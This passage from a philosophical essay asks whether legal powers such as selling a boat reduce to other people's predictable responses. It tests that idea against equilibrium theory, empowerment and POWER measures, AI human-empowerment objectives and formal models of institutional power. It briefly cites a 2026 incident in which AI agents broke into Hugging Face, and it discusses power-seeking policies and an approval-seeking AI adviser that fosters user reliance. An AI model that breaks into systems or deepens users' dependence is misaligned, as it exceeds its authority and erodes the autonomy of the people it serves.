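None of this is a problem for a reductionist who already includes psychological facts in the reduction. But it captures only part of what Hart meant by accepting a rule, because a guard could sacrifice a great deal to obey the rules himself without ever criticising a fisherman who broke them.

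### Searle against Hindriks and Guala

Philosophers have had a similar argument about institutions in general. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle (2015) argues that a knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a twenty-dollar bill works as money only because people collectively accept it as money. Property, marriage and government also depend on collective acceptance. They give people what Searle calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties, permissions and authorisations. He says these powers give people reasons for action that don't depend on their desires. For example, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it even if they don't want to and would gain nothing by it.

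Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, think game theory can describe all this. They imagine two tribes, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze cattle on opposite banks of a river until it dries up. If both tribes graze the same land, they fight and get nothing. If only one grazes it, that tribe gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, they get 1 each. They can avoid fighting if the Nuer graze only north of the old riverbed and the Dinka only south of it. If land is equally likely to lie on either side, each tribe gets 1.5 on average, and neither can gain by being the only one to depart from this arrangement. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players tie their choices to a shared signal. An outsider sees a regularity, but the tribes experience it as a pair of rules. On their account, the word "property" only abbreviates these rules, much as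 Ross had said of "ownership". If the tribes' elders had declared the border, their words would have had "no more creative power than a coin toss".

To cover duties that go against self-interest, Guala and Hindriks subtract an amount from the payoff of anyone who breaks the rule. In Basu's example, cheating someone who cooperates yields 8 instead of 7, so subtracting more than 1 makes cooperation an equilibrium. The amount may represent guilt, other people's resentment or an official penalty.

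Guala and Hindriks say less about the power to transfer property. They say their theory can include it by adding selling to the list of things the Nuer may do with their land, while the rule that land north of the riverbed is Nuer land stays the same. But that rule can't stay the same, because if a Nuer herdsman sells a northern field to a Dinka, the field is still north of the riverbed but is no longer Nuer land. The rule has to mention sales as well as geography. The harbour game shows how to do this by giving a particular person control of the signal, as if one of the drivers at a traffic light held the switch. A power to sell is control over the signal that the players' strategies depend on, whereas a right to graze is part of the behaviour those strategies prescribe.

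Searle was replying to *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, a companion paper by Hindriks and Guala (2014) in which the signal is who occupied the land first and the strategies are instructions such as "use if you were first". Searle objects that owners don't have to use what they own. Hindriks and Guala sum up these strategies by saying that the first occupier has a *right* to use the land, and Searle asks where that right came from.

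Guala and Hindriks can answer Searle's objection for grazing, because they treat a permission as the absence of a prohibition. The Dinka face a penalty if they graze north of the riverbed and the Nuer don't, so the Nuer may graze there or leave the grass to grow. But a power isn't the absence of a prohibition, since the thief may sign whatever he likes and still can't sell the boat. In the harbour game, he differs from the owner in how other people would respond to his signature. So the equilibrium account can meet the objection for powers too, though not in the way Guala and Hindriks try to.

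Searle also argues that property can't depend on an equilibrium, because vast inequality disadvantages many people. But an equilibrium doesn't have to be good for everyone. A poor man may hate the way his society distributes boats and still gain nothing by seizing one on his own.

Searle's example of promising is more troubling. Leaving legal enforcement aside, his only reason for driving on the right is that everyone else does. But he keeps promises for a different reason, and thinks he would have to keep his even if most people broke most of theirs. He seems right. A guard who accepts the rules will likewise say that he backs the buyer because the boat is hers, not because the fisherman will back her too. But an equilibrium could still explain why a harbour has such a practice and why it lasts. Searle accepts that the institution of promising would disappear if everybody always broke their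 promises.

In *Understanding institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) replied to Searle and other critics that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories of normativity, and should identify the mechanisms that let people override selfish desires. This is a reasonable aim for social science, but it gives up part of the reduction. Their model assigns the same cost parameter to a guard who obeys out of shame and one who obeys out of fear, if they resist temptation equally well. The parameter measures how strongly each guard responds to a rule. Hindriks and Guala leave open Searle's question of whether the rule gives the guard a reason that doesn't depend on his desires.

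### Forged deeds and forgotten laws

A forged deed is a hard test for the equilibrium account. The guard and the fisherman can see the deed but not who signed it. If the forgery satisfies them, the forger changes how they act just as the owner would have. He then seems to have authority over who gets the boat, and neither the guard nor the fisherman has made a mistake in the game, since each has done the best he could given what the other did.

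But if both men would switch back on learning who wrote the deed, they are following the rule "back the buyer if the owner signed", and the deed is only their evidence that she did. Hindriks and Guala think an institution exists only if the players can represent its rules. They contrast institutions with the behaviour of speckled wood butterflies. A male that reaches a patch of sunlight first nearly always keeps it, and the intruder leaves after a brief skirmish. This is an equilibrium, but the butterflies can't misapply a rule as the men at the harbour can, because they have no rule in mind. The account can therefore explain error, but only by including what people take the rule to be, as Hart had insisted.

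Searle's account needs a similar qualification. If property exists only because people collectively accept it, a forged deed that everybody accepts would seem to transfer ownership of the boat. He can avoid this by saying that people accept the general rule about deeds rather than each sale, which fits his distinction between an institution and the facts within it.

Sometimes officials honour an invalid act without being deceived. Mailath and colleagues give the example of the US government imprisoning Japanese Americans and taking their property without due process during the Second World War. They call this clearly unlawful, although every court up to the Supreme Court behaved as if it were lawful. But their definition of authority can't explain why it was unlawful, because the government's orders did affect how people behaved. Their judgment relies instead on the constitution and on some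 test of what counts as American law. A reductionist could look for that test in the courts' wider practice. If judges went on treating the guarantee of due process as binding in other cases, the internment broke a rule that they themselves accepted.

This works less well when the departure is general and lasting. After the United States took California from Mexico, courts there kept applying Mexican law for a long time. Mailath and colleagues say people were behaving as if a law existed when it didn't. It seems more natural to say Mexican law was still the law there, because officials accepted it.

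Valid laws can also go ignored. Connecticut banned contraceptives for many years while shops sold them openly. Hindriks and Guala report that in 2010 ten French ministers proposed repealing a 1799 law that forbade women to wear trousers. They also note that many American drivers treat a 65 mph speed limit as if it were 75. Hodgson (2015) comments in *On defining institutions* that outcomes such as equilibria are usually a poor basis for definitions. But even a forgotten law may affect what officials do. The Supreme Court eventually overturned the Connecticut ban, and the French ministers thought there was something to repeal. Both treated an ignored rule as law because it had passed the usual test for a statute.

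The equilibrium account does worse when people ignore a single valid act. Suppose the owner signs a valid deed selling her boat, but she is so popular that everyone at the harbour keeps backing her against the buyer. By the definition of authority, she had no power to sell, because nobody acted on her message. A lawyer would say that she sold the boat and that the people at the harbour are now helping her keep what isn't hers. An equilibrium theorist can agree with the lawyer if judges in the capital would decide for the buyer, or if the people at the harbour know that they are breaking their own rule.

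For the same reason, Mailath and colleagues think that a court can lose its authority by using it. In one of their models, a court can ban speeding, but if more than half of the drivers ignore a ban, nobody will obey the court again. A court that gives enough weight to the future therefore issues a ban only when enough drivers will comply. They suggest that the wartime Supreme Court faced a similar choice, because the country might have ignored a ruling against internment. Lawyers would say that a court keeps the same jurisdiction even after people ignore it. An equilibrium theorist can agree, but only while other officials still treat the court's rulings as binding.

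## What a measure of control over outcomes registers (2005 to the present)

On the equilibrium account, an owner can sell her boat because other people will switch their support to the buyer if she signs. Since 2005, researchers in artificial life and machine learning have developed measures of how much control an agent has over what happens next, whether the agent is a bacterium, a robot or a person. The formulas have no term for rights, but if legal powers are only predictable responses by other people, the formulas will count powers like the owner's anyway.

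### Two numbers for control

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the first of these numbers in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and that a person with money in the bank has more things she can do. To measure such advantages on a single scale, they borrowed from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's action as a message and the later state of its sensors as what arrives at the other end. Other versions use the later state of the world itself. If A is the action and S′ is the later state in either sense, the information that the state carries about the action is

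**I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).**

Here H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning what the agent did, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Empowerment is the largest value this difference can take, over every way *p*(*a*) of choosing among the available actions:

**empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(A; S′).**

Empowerment is measured in bits. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their introduction, also called *Empowerment*. Someone who can reach eight outcomes has three bits, and someone whose actions make no difference has none.

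Because empowerment is a maximum, it doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with a hundred actions, ninety-nine of which have the same effect. If the agent chose among them at random, the outcome would carry less than a tenth of a bit of information about its choice. Its empowerment is still a full bit, because it could produce each of the two effects half the time. This suits legal powers, since an owner who hardly ever thinks of selling her boat can still sell it.

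The second number is POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used it to prove that, in many simplified environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open. A goal *R* assigns a reward to each state of the world. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the most reward that a perfect planner can expect in total, starting from state *s*, if a reward *t* steps away counts for γ*ᵗ* of its full value. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Then

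**POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over many goals *R*, of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].**

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward.

Neither formula has a separate place for other people, because from an agent's point of view they are part of the environment. Both formulas use the probability that an action *a* will lead to a later state *s*′. If a guard stands between the two and may respond in various ways *b*, that probability is

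**P(*s*′ | *a*) = Σ P(*b* | *a*) × P(*s*′ | *a*, *b*), adding over the guard's possible responses *b*.**

A legal power can affect the score through the guard's responses, even though the formula has no term for it. Money in the bank already works this way. It gives a person options only because clerks and shopkeepers respond to it. The probabilities have to describe what *would* happen if she signed, as in the condition drawn from Corbin. Salge and colleagues require the same of empowerment, and rule out cases in which a common cause produces both the action and the outcome.

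### Signing a deed as a noisy signal

Suppose the owner is abroad and her boat lies behind a locked gate in the harbour. Her only way to affect what happens to it is to sign a deed of sale and have it sent to the guard. If she signs, the guard hands the boat to the buyer with probability *q*. Without a deed he never does. Engineers call this a Z-channel, a connection in which one of two signals always gets through correctly and the other sometimes fails.

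Let *s* be the probability that she signs, and let *h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) be the uncertainty about an event of probability *x*. The buyer gets the boat with probability *sq*, so the information is

**I = *h*(*sq*) − *s* × *h*(*q*).**

If *q* is one half, the best choice of *s* is 0.4, which gives *h*(0.2) − 0.4 × 1 = 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. For any *q* between 0 and 1, the maximum is

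**log₂(1 + *q*(1 − *q*)^((1 − *q*)/*q*)).**

POWER depends on assumptions about goals. Suppose that whoever has the boat after the guard's decision keeps it for good, and that each goal gives the two possible endings independent random rewards between 0 and 1. An owner with no control gets a random draw, which averages 1/2. With full control she gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3. With partial control, POWER is 1/2 + *q*/6.

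| Chance that the guard honours her deed | Empowerment, in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Her legal power is the same in every row. In the bottom row her deed is still valid, but her empowerment is zero, as it would be if she had never owned a boat.

### The forger's score

Suppose that a forger signs the owner's name on a deed to the same buyer, and the guard honours forged deeds as often as real ones. The forger has the same two choices as the owner, and they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so at *q* = 0.9 his empowerment is 0.76 bits, the same as the owner's. A thief whose bolt cutters get the boat to the buyer nine times in ten also has an empowerment of 0.76 bits.

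A different formula of the same kind wouldn't help. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from the set of futures that each person's choices could produce. One person is at least as powerful as another if her set contains everything in his. This comparison can't rank people whose sets only partly overlap, so a researcher who wants a number has to weight the futures. The paper treats POWER and empowerment as two ways of doing this. But if the owner and the forger can produce the same futures, any number computed from those futures will be the same for both.

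This is close to how Holmes's bad man looks at the harbour. Like him, neither formula distinguishes a fine from an equal tax, and a legislator who can pass only unenforceable statutes gets no empowerment from passing them. The two approaches agree because both start by leaving out everything except consequences.

The scores can still be useful in a well-run harbour. Suppose the guard honours nine in ten of the owner's deeds but only one in twenty forgeries. The owner's empowerment is then 0.76 bits, the forger's is 0.03, and that of a fishmonger who signs his own name to a deed for her boat is zero. Anyone who knew how this harbour worked could pick out the owner by her score, and the modest claim that powers track enforcement requires no more than that. Without that knowledge, a score of 0.03 could belong to a forger whose deeds seldom work or to an owner whose guard seldom does his job.

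### Which differences count as different outcomes

Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions are the same if only the visible page matters, but they differ if the feeling in each hand matters too. Similarly, signing a deed makes a difference if the description of the world includes the ink on the paper, even when no guard ever reads the deed. The owner then has one bit of control, the same amount as anyone else with a pen.

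The choice of outcome can make a large difference to the measure. In the example used with Corbin's condition, the owner's signature raised the chance of a court order for the buyer from 5% to 95%, but the sheriff carried out only one order in ten. The owner's empowerment is 0.71 bits if the outcome is the court's order, and 0.04 bits if it is the buyer getting the boat.

Klyubin and colleagues answered their question by counting only what the agent later perceives. They pointed out that a surgeon may see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, you will never know you have this control. On their definition, an owner abroad who never hears what became of her boat has no empowerment over it, however reliable the guard is. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the later state, as does the table above. This works better for sales,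 because a sale doesn't depend on whether the seller hears about it.

A researcher might try to count the legal power directly by adding the title to the description of the world. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes a simulation that shows how such an addition can change the score. An agent on an endless grid can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. The simulation then adds a box that the agent can push. When the agent's sensor reading included the box's position, its empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits. When the reading left the box out, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could push the box in both cases.

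Adding title works in a similar way. If the state includes who owns the boat, the owner's signature changes the state whatever the guard does. She has only two actions, so her empowerment can be at most one bit, and the title alone provides it. Her empowerment is now one bit in every row of the table, and the guard, who used to determine her whole score, no longer affects it.

There are now three possible endings: the buyer gets both the boat and the title, the buyer gets the title but not the boat, or nothing changes. If goals give these endings independent random rewards, POWER is 0.67 both when the guard always honours her deed and when he never does. It falls slightly in between, to 0.65 at *q* = 0.5, because signing then leads to an ending she can't predict. The equal scores at the two extremes make sense as a measure of her legal power, but not of her control of the boat.

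In any case, the owner's new score depends on a rule the modeller chose earlier, that her valid deed moves the title and a forged one doesn't. Anyone can find the box by looking, but the modeller needs that rule to say where the title is. Without it, the owner would be back to the figures in the table. Tracking the harbour's paper register instead would require no such rule, since anyone can read what the clerk wrote, but the forger can get the clerk to write in it too.

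A researcher can make a milder version of the same choice by choosing which goals to average over. Turner and colleagues note that POWER depends on this selection. If every goal gives a reward of 1 when the buyer has the boat and 0 otherwise, the owner's POWER is *q*. But if the guard were going to give the buyer the boat whatever the owner did, the owner's POWER would be 1. Oberman objects that POWER mixes up control with luck in this way. The 0.50 in the bottom row of the table is another example, because it is the average value of the endings to someone who can't choose between them.

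### How long to wait, and which guard to expect

Both scores also depend on how far ahead one looks. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for each square of a small maze and got scores from 1 to 2.32 bits looking one step ahead, and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits looking ten steps ahead. If the guard deals with deeds each morning, an owner who signs at noon has no empowerment over the boat for the rest of the day.

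A longer horizon can help separate the owner from the forger. Suppose the guard honours nine in ten deeds, genuine or forged, but each year there is a one in four chance that somebody discovers a forgery and takes the boat back. After a week, both the owner and the forger have about 0.76 bits of empowerment. After five years, the forger's buyer still has the boat only about 21 times in 100, so the forger's empowerment has fallen to 0.12 bits while the owner's is still 0.76. POWER has no fixed horizon, but a small γ gives little weight to discoveries made years later. If nobody ever discovers the forgery, neither measure can separate the owner from the forger.

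The measure depends as much on the model of the officials as on the horizon. Suppose two guards share the job, each working half the days at random. One always honours a signed deed and the other never does. For an owner who can't tell who is on duty, *q* = 0.5 and empowerment is 0.32 bits. If she can find out before choosing whether to sign, her empowerment is one bit on half the days and zero on the others, an average of 0.5 bits. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing more about the state of the world can raise an agent's average empowerment but never lowers it.

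Holmes's students would recognise information about which guard is on duty as something a lawyer could sell. It raises the client's score from 0.32 to 0.5 without changing what she owns. The increase is a useful measure of what the advice is worth, but the score measures how well placed she is to plan. If the lawyer gets the duty roster wrong, the client's estimate of her empowerment will be wrong too. Salge and colleagues distinguish this estimate from her actual empowerment, which depends on the world rather than her beliefs about it. Both differ from her power to sell what she owns, which she has whichever guard is on duty.

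### Permission without a new option

These measures register consent less easily than a sale, because consent need not change what anyone does afterwards. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's boat out every Sunday, knowing she is too timid to complain. One week she decides she likes him and tells him he may. He goes on taking it out as before, but he no longer wrongs her.

If the state records only who is using the boat, her empowerment over it is zero, because he takes it whatever she tells him. If he always took it with her permission and never without, she would have one bit. If he always took it with permission and half the time without, she would have 0.32 bits, because this is the same Z-channel the other way round. So her score measures how much he respects her wishes. It is lowest when he ignores them, even though in every case her permission determines whether he wrongs her by taking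 the boat.

A defender of the measures could include both people's thoughts and feelings in the state. He may feel less guilty after she says yes, and she may resent him less. Her score would rise if those feelings reliably followed her words, but a man without a conscience, who would feel no guilt either way, can have permission too. The modeller could also add "he has permission" to the state, which would make the measure count the permission just as adding title made it count the sale.

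### Measures that model people's habits and norms

Newer measures put more about people into the calculation. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a quantity that an AI system could try to increase for the people around it without guessing what they wanted. Their measure asks how likely a person is to achieve each of many possible goals. If *V*(*g*) is her chance of achieving goal *g*, her power in bits is

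**W = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ, adding over all the goals.**

They suggest ζ = 2, which gives more weight to goals the owner can achieve reliably. Suppose her possible goals are for the buyer to have the boat and for the boat to stay where it is. If she makes no mistakes, she achieves the first with probability *q* and the second for certain, so her power is log₂(1 + *q*²). She and the forger, who has the same chances, both score 0.86 bits at *q* = 0.9 and 0.01 bits at *q* = 0.1.

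They estimate *V*(*g*) in a new way. Their model of a person includes her beliefs about what other people will do, her habits and her mistakes, and they expect social norms to shape both the beliefs and the habits. Suppose the harbour has a custom that families don't sell their boats. When the owner wants to sell, half the time she follows the custom and doesn't sign. At *q* = 0.9, her chance of selling falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and her power falls from 0.86 bits to 0.27. The rules about deeds haven't changed, and the guard would treat her deed as before, but the calculation now includes the norm as a habit that gets in her way.

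An owner can sell to anyone who will buy, and empowerment rises with every additional buyer whose purchase would count as a different outcome. Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for mistakes, so a person who often picks the wrong item from a long list can lose power when the list grows. In their simplest model, the best number of options is about *e*^β − 1, where β describes how reliably the person chooses, which gives about six options for β = 2. This is reasonable as a description of choosing a buyer, but a seventh potential buyer doesn't reduce the owner's legal power to sell.

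Heitzig and Potham tested their approach on a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing which square she wanted to reach. Nobody owned anything in this grid, but in a harbour, a robot trained this way might have reason to open a padlock on somebody else's boat. It would also count the owner's loss, because Heitzig and Potham add up power across people in a way that favours those who have least. With their suggested settings, giving more power to someone who already has at least one bit can't make up for taking another person from one bit of power to zero. But if someone's only remaining choice is what to do with a boat, this protects them equally whether they own the boat or stole it.

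In a later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) state the underlying assumption as an axiom. A person's ability to achieve a goal depends only on the probabilities of the possible sequences of states, given how she and everyone else will behave. Norms can therefore affect her score only by affecting what people do. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to follow helpful norms, since people who count on each other to follow a norm would achieve less if the robot broke it. They also say that a simple robot maximising empowerment would ignore norms. They give no formal analysis of either point, and the second is about the robot's own conduct. The empowerment formula still includes norms that other people follow, because those change the probabilities. For instance, the owner has her 0.76 bits because the guard habitually honours deeds.

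Oberman's own measure concerns a person who takes advice from an AI system. She follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what she had planned. Someone who uses a navigation app may check its directions at first, then stop checking, and a year later be unable to find the way alone. In the model, reliance changes after each message according to

**next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),**

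where η is how strongly the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Because the adviser's own messages change ε, a check that people rarely follow the system when it is first released doesn't limit how much they will rely on it later. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for users' approval has no reason to encourage reliance in conversations of fifteen rounds, but does in conversations of sixteen.

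Oberman measures the person's power by what she can *guarantee* even if the adviser sends the worst possible messages for her purposes. Suppose the owner wants to sell, follows her adviser 30 percent of the time, and has a guard who honours nine deeds in ten. She can guarantee at most a 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 chance that the buyer gets the boat. If the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, the real chance is 0.9, but her guarantee is still 0.63. In both cases, only her signature can sell the boat, and a deed she signs on bad advice is ordinarily as valid as any other.

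Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out some important things about advice. A person may use what the adviser says to make a better plan of her own, the advice may change what she wants, and her skills may decline if she doesn't use them. In the model, the guard's behaviour is also part of the ordinary probabilities, whereas the adviser might do anything. Oberman connects this worst-case assumption with the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else *could* interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

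If the model lets the guard do anything physically possible, no owner can guarantee a sale, because any guard can keep the gate shut. The measure therefore gives the same result for an owner whose guard has to honour her deed and one whose guard merely happens to. To distinguish them, the modeller would have to exclude unlawful refusals from the first guard's possible actions, and would need the harbour's rules to identify those refusals.

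## Formal models that keep legal power separate from ability (1996 to 2026)

To tell the owner from the forger, a modeller has to put the harbour's rules into the model. Logicians and computer scientists have been doing this since the 1990s, often to build software that can reason about contracts, auctions and regulations. Much of their work starts from *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996), in which Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot analysed a power as one act's counting as another. They wrote Eᵢ*A* for "person *i* brings it about that *A*". As Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, explain, a power then has the form

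**Eᵢ*A* ⇒ₛ Eᵢ*B*,**

which means that in institution *s*, *i*'s bringing about *A* counts as *i*'s bringing about *B*. In the harbour, the owner's putting her signature on a deed counts as her making the buyer the new owner. No such statement is true of the forger, so he can produce an identical sheet of paper without selling anything.

Sergot later helped turn this idea into working programs. In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt give the example of banging a table with a mallet, which closes a meeting only if the chair does it. They call an act valid only if the person had the power to do it at that moment. Their programs specify physical capabilities, powers, permissions and sanctions separately, so the designer of an automated auction can deal with a forbidden bid by penalising the bidder, stopping the bid from being transmitted, or changing the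 rules so that it doesn't count. Stith's captain could similarly choose to punish the sergeant or void his order.

Programmers don't always keep legal power separate from ability. One model represents a power by listing who is "able to exercise" it. For example, a professor is able to place a student under an obligation to write a conference paper. In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt object that the model never explains what "able" means here, which is what Holmes and Hart disagreed about.

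The programming language eFLINT separates legal power from ability. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) explains that an entry for a legal act states who performs it, who receives its effects, and which facts it creates or ends. The paper's example is an official or priest who helps a couple to marry, which ends a "marriage attempt" and creates a valid marriage. The paper also keeps power separate from permission. But somebody has to decide which legal description fits the events before the program can apply the rules. If a clerk enters the forged deed as "the owner signed", the program will work out the consequences of a sale that never happened.

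Other logicians make physical ability part of having a power. Herzig and colleagues divide facts into physical and institutional ones. An agent can change institutional facts only by a physical act, and only if she has the right role. In one of their examples, a policeman puts up a sign at a water basin and the farmers lose their permission to pump from it, although their pumps still work. In this logic, an act has the same physical effects whoever performs it. In a real town, though, the farmers would probably take more notice of a policeman's sign than of an identical one put up by a rival farmer. The logic also has no way to create or repeal rules about what counts as what, so its agents cannot legislate.

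*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) presents one of the logics of "seeing to it that" something is so. It formalizes a power as ◇[*a*]X*φ*, which means that it is possible for agent *a* to see to it that *φ* is true at the next moment. The paper acknowledges that "possible" here means physically possible, whereas Hohfeld distinguished legal power from the physical power needed to exercise it. Under this formula, Corbin's testator loses the power to make a will once he is too weak to sign.

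### The owner, the broker and the creditor

*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, October 2026) presents a model that represents abilities and powers separately and then detects mismatches between them. The model is meant to help people design systems of AI agents, which may have tools that let them do more than their designers intended. The paper mentions the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

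They represent abilities with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens sit in places. An action uses up tokens from some places and adds tokens to others, and nobody can perform it unless the tokens it needs are there. If *M* is the present arrangement of tokens, then agent *a* can do *t* at *M* when *a* is one of the agents assigned to *t* and the tokens for *t* are in place. Beside the net, they keep a list *I* of everyone's current powers and duties. Each action *t* updates the list by the rule

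**new *I* = (*I* without whatever *t* ends) together with whatever *t* begins.**

In their main example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them for her. A creditor can have the broker declared bankrupt and then seize the goods. (They took the idea loosely from a dispute over a collection of Star Wars Lego, and they don't claim to follow the actual law of consignment.) These are the rules:

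| Event | What begins | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement starts | The owner's powers to instruct the broker and to terminate the arrangement; the broker's power to sell; the creditor's power to bankrupt him | |
| The owner instructs the broker | The broker's duty to sell | The owner's power to instruct him |
| The broker sells | | His duty to sell |
| The owner terminates the arrangement | | The broker's power to sell; the owner's power to terminate |
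| The creditor bankrupts the broker | The creditor's power to seize the goods | The broker's power to sell; the creditor's power to bankrupt him |
| The creditor seizes the goods | | The creditor's power to seize them |

Suppose the broker sells the goods on the owner's instructions. He can't sell them again, because they are gone, but no rule ends his power when he uses it. He keeps it until the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt. Marino and colleagues call this an *ungrounded power*, meaning one that its holder can never exercise.

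If the creditor bankrupts the broker after the owner has instructed him but before he has sold anything, the broker loses his power to sell. He can still sell the goods, because they and the token that represents his mandate are still in his shop. This is an *illegitimate ability*. Bankruptcy doesn't end his duty to sell, so the rules require him to make a sale that he has no power to make. If the creditor then seizes the goods, the broker still has the duty but can no longer perform it.

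Marino and colleagues call a situation *aligned* if nobody has an ungrounded power or duty and nobody has an illegitimate ability. The test for a grounded power is weak, since its holder need only be able to perform the act at some point in some possible course of events. An owner whose guard never honours her deeds has no empowerment over her boat, but her power to sell it is still grounded because she can sign. The condition on abilities is very strict, since every action that anyone can perform must fall under a power. A net that included the broker's ability to whistle would count as misaligned unless he also had a legal power to whistle. The definition therefore makes sense only if the modeller leaves out actions that have no legal significance.

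### Which layer to repair

Their lemma is that if someone changes the rules but not the net, the reachable arrangements of tokens, and therefore everyone's abilities, stay the same. This is because every sequence of events in the full model is also possible in the net, since the full model only adds a list of powers and duties. Conversely, any sequence in the net can happen in the full model, because the list can always be updated after each action and never prevents the next one.

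This leads to a theorem about repairs. A designer can get rid of a mismatch by taking away the half that is there or by adding the half that is missing, and the two repairs belong to different layers:

| Mismatch | Taking something away | Adding something |
|---|---|---|
| A power without the ability to use it | Change the rules so that the power ends | Change the physical process so that its holder can act |
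| An ability without the power | Change the physical process so that the agent can't act | Change the rules so that the agent has the power |

Marino and colleagues allow only repairs that remove something, unless the designer has a separate reason to add something. Otherwise a designer could deal with the bankrupt broker by restoring his power to sell. They repair the example by hand, adding a rule that a sale ends the broker's power and making bankruptcy use up his mandate token. They also require that the goods can still end up sold, returned to the owner's control or seized, because a model in which nobody can do anything would count as perfectly aligned.

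The theorem leaves out one obvious kind of repair, in which the law changes which acts count as using a power. A statute that lets someone else sign for Corbin's testator does this without making him physically able to sign or taking away his power. The model records which actions each power covers, but its definition of a repair doesn't include changing that record.

### Putting the guard into the net

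The lemma shows that the law can change while everyone's abilities stay the same. This does not by itself refute the reduction, because it follows directly from how Marino and colleagues set up the model. They let an action happen whenever its tokens are in place, whatever powers and duties are on the list. If they had also required the agent to have the power, as a computer system does when it refuses a user without the right permission, the lemma would be false.

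The model also lets its user combine any set of rules with any net. A reductionist denies that every such combination describes a possible harbour. A spreadsheet with separate columns for water and H₂O could likewise list a glass that contained one without the other, but this wouldn't show that such a glass could exist.

The net also omits some facts that a reductionist cares about. A reductionist explains powers by what officials *would* do, but the net shows what people *can* do, and Marino and colleagues stipulate that an agent who can act need not do so. Two harbours could have the same net even if the guards in one would hand the boat to the buyer and the guards in the other would hand it to whoever paid them most.

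Suppose we add a guard who lets the broker's customers take the goods away only while the broker has the power to sell them. The list *I* isn't a physical thing in the harbour, so the guard has to go by something that is, such as a notice on the wall, an entry in a register or his own memory. The modeller therefore has to give the broker's power its own place in the net, with a token there while the power lasts. There are only finitely many powers and duties, so the modeller could do the same for all of them.

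The lemma is still true of this larger net, but it no longer describes an ordinary change in the law. It compares harbours with the same net and different rules. Because the net now includes the guard's habits, the lemma describes a case where the legislature has changed the rules and the guard keeps following the old ones. If he follows the new rules, the net changes too, and so do people's abilities. The repaired example already depends on something like this. In the diagram, bankruptcy removes the broker's mandate token, but in a real shop somebody would have to take away his keys or warn his customers.

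The reductionist can still say that the broker's power consists only of the tokens the guard responds to and the guard's responses. An opponent can point again to the forger, who puts a token where the guard looks for one although the list gives the forger no power. The model can represent this mismatch only because the modeller kept a separate list. The mathematics is the same whether that list is shorthand for what a well-informed guard would do or a record of what the rules require.

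Sileno, Boer and van Engers use an extended kind of Petri net to argue that "counts as", the relation between acts and their legal meaning, is something closer to *supervenience*, rather than a purely logical or a causal connection. Supervenience might suit the reductionist better. One kind of fact supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second does too. Marino and colleagues' model has this feature once the rules are fixed, because the sequence of actions then settles who has which power. For the reduction to succeed, the rules would also have to depend on what people in the harbour do, but the modeller simply writes them down without representing where they come from.

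The model is also limited as an account of legal power because it can't represent nullity. The list changes in the same way whether or not the person acting had the power to act. If the bankrupt broker sells the goods, his duty to sell ends just as it would after a proper sale. Marino and colleagues say they use powers to judge whether an action was legitimate, and don't determine whether an act without power achieves its intended legal effect. In the programs Artikis and colleagues describe, such an act doesn't achieve that effect, just as a stranger with a mallet can't close the meeting. The model's updates also depend on which action occurs, not on who performs it, so a modeller has to define the forger's signature and the owner's as different actions from the start to give them different legal effects.

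### Scores for the people in a workflow

Earlier in 2026, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues, in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, had used Petri nets to measure physical ability alone. They compared four scores. Two depend on where an agent's actions come in a process, and the other two, the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, come from the study of voting. If agents join a group one at a time in random order, an agent's Shapley–Shubik score is the chance that the group first becomes able to finish the job when that agent joins.

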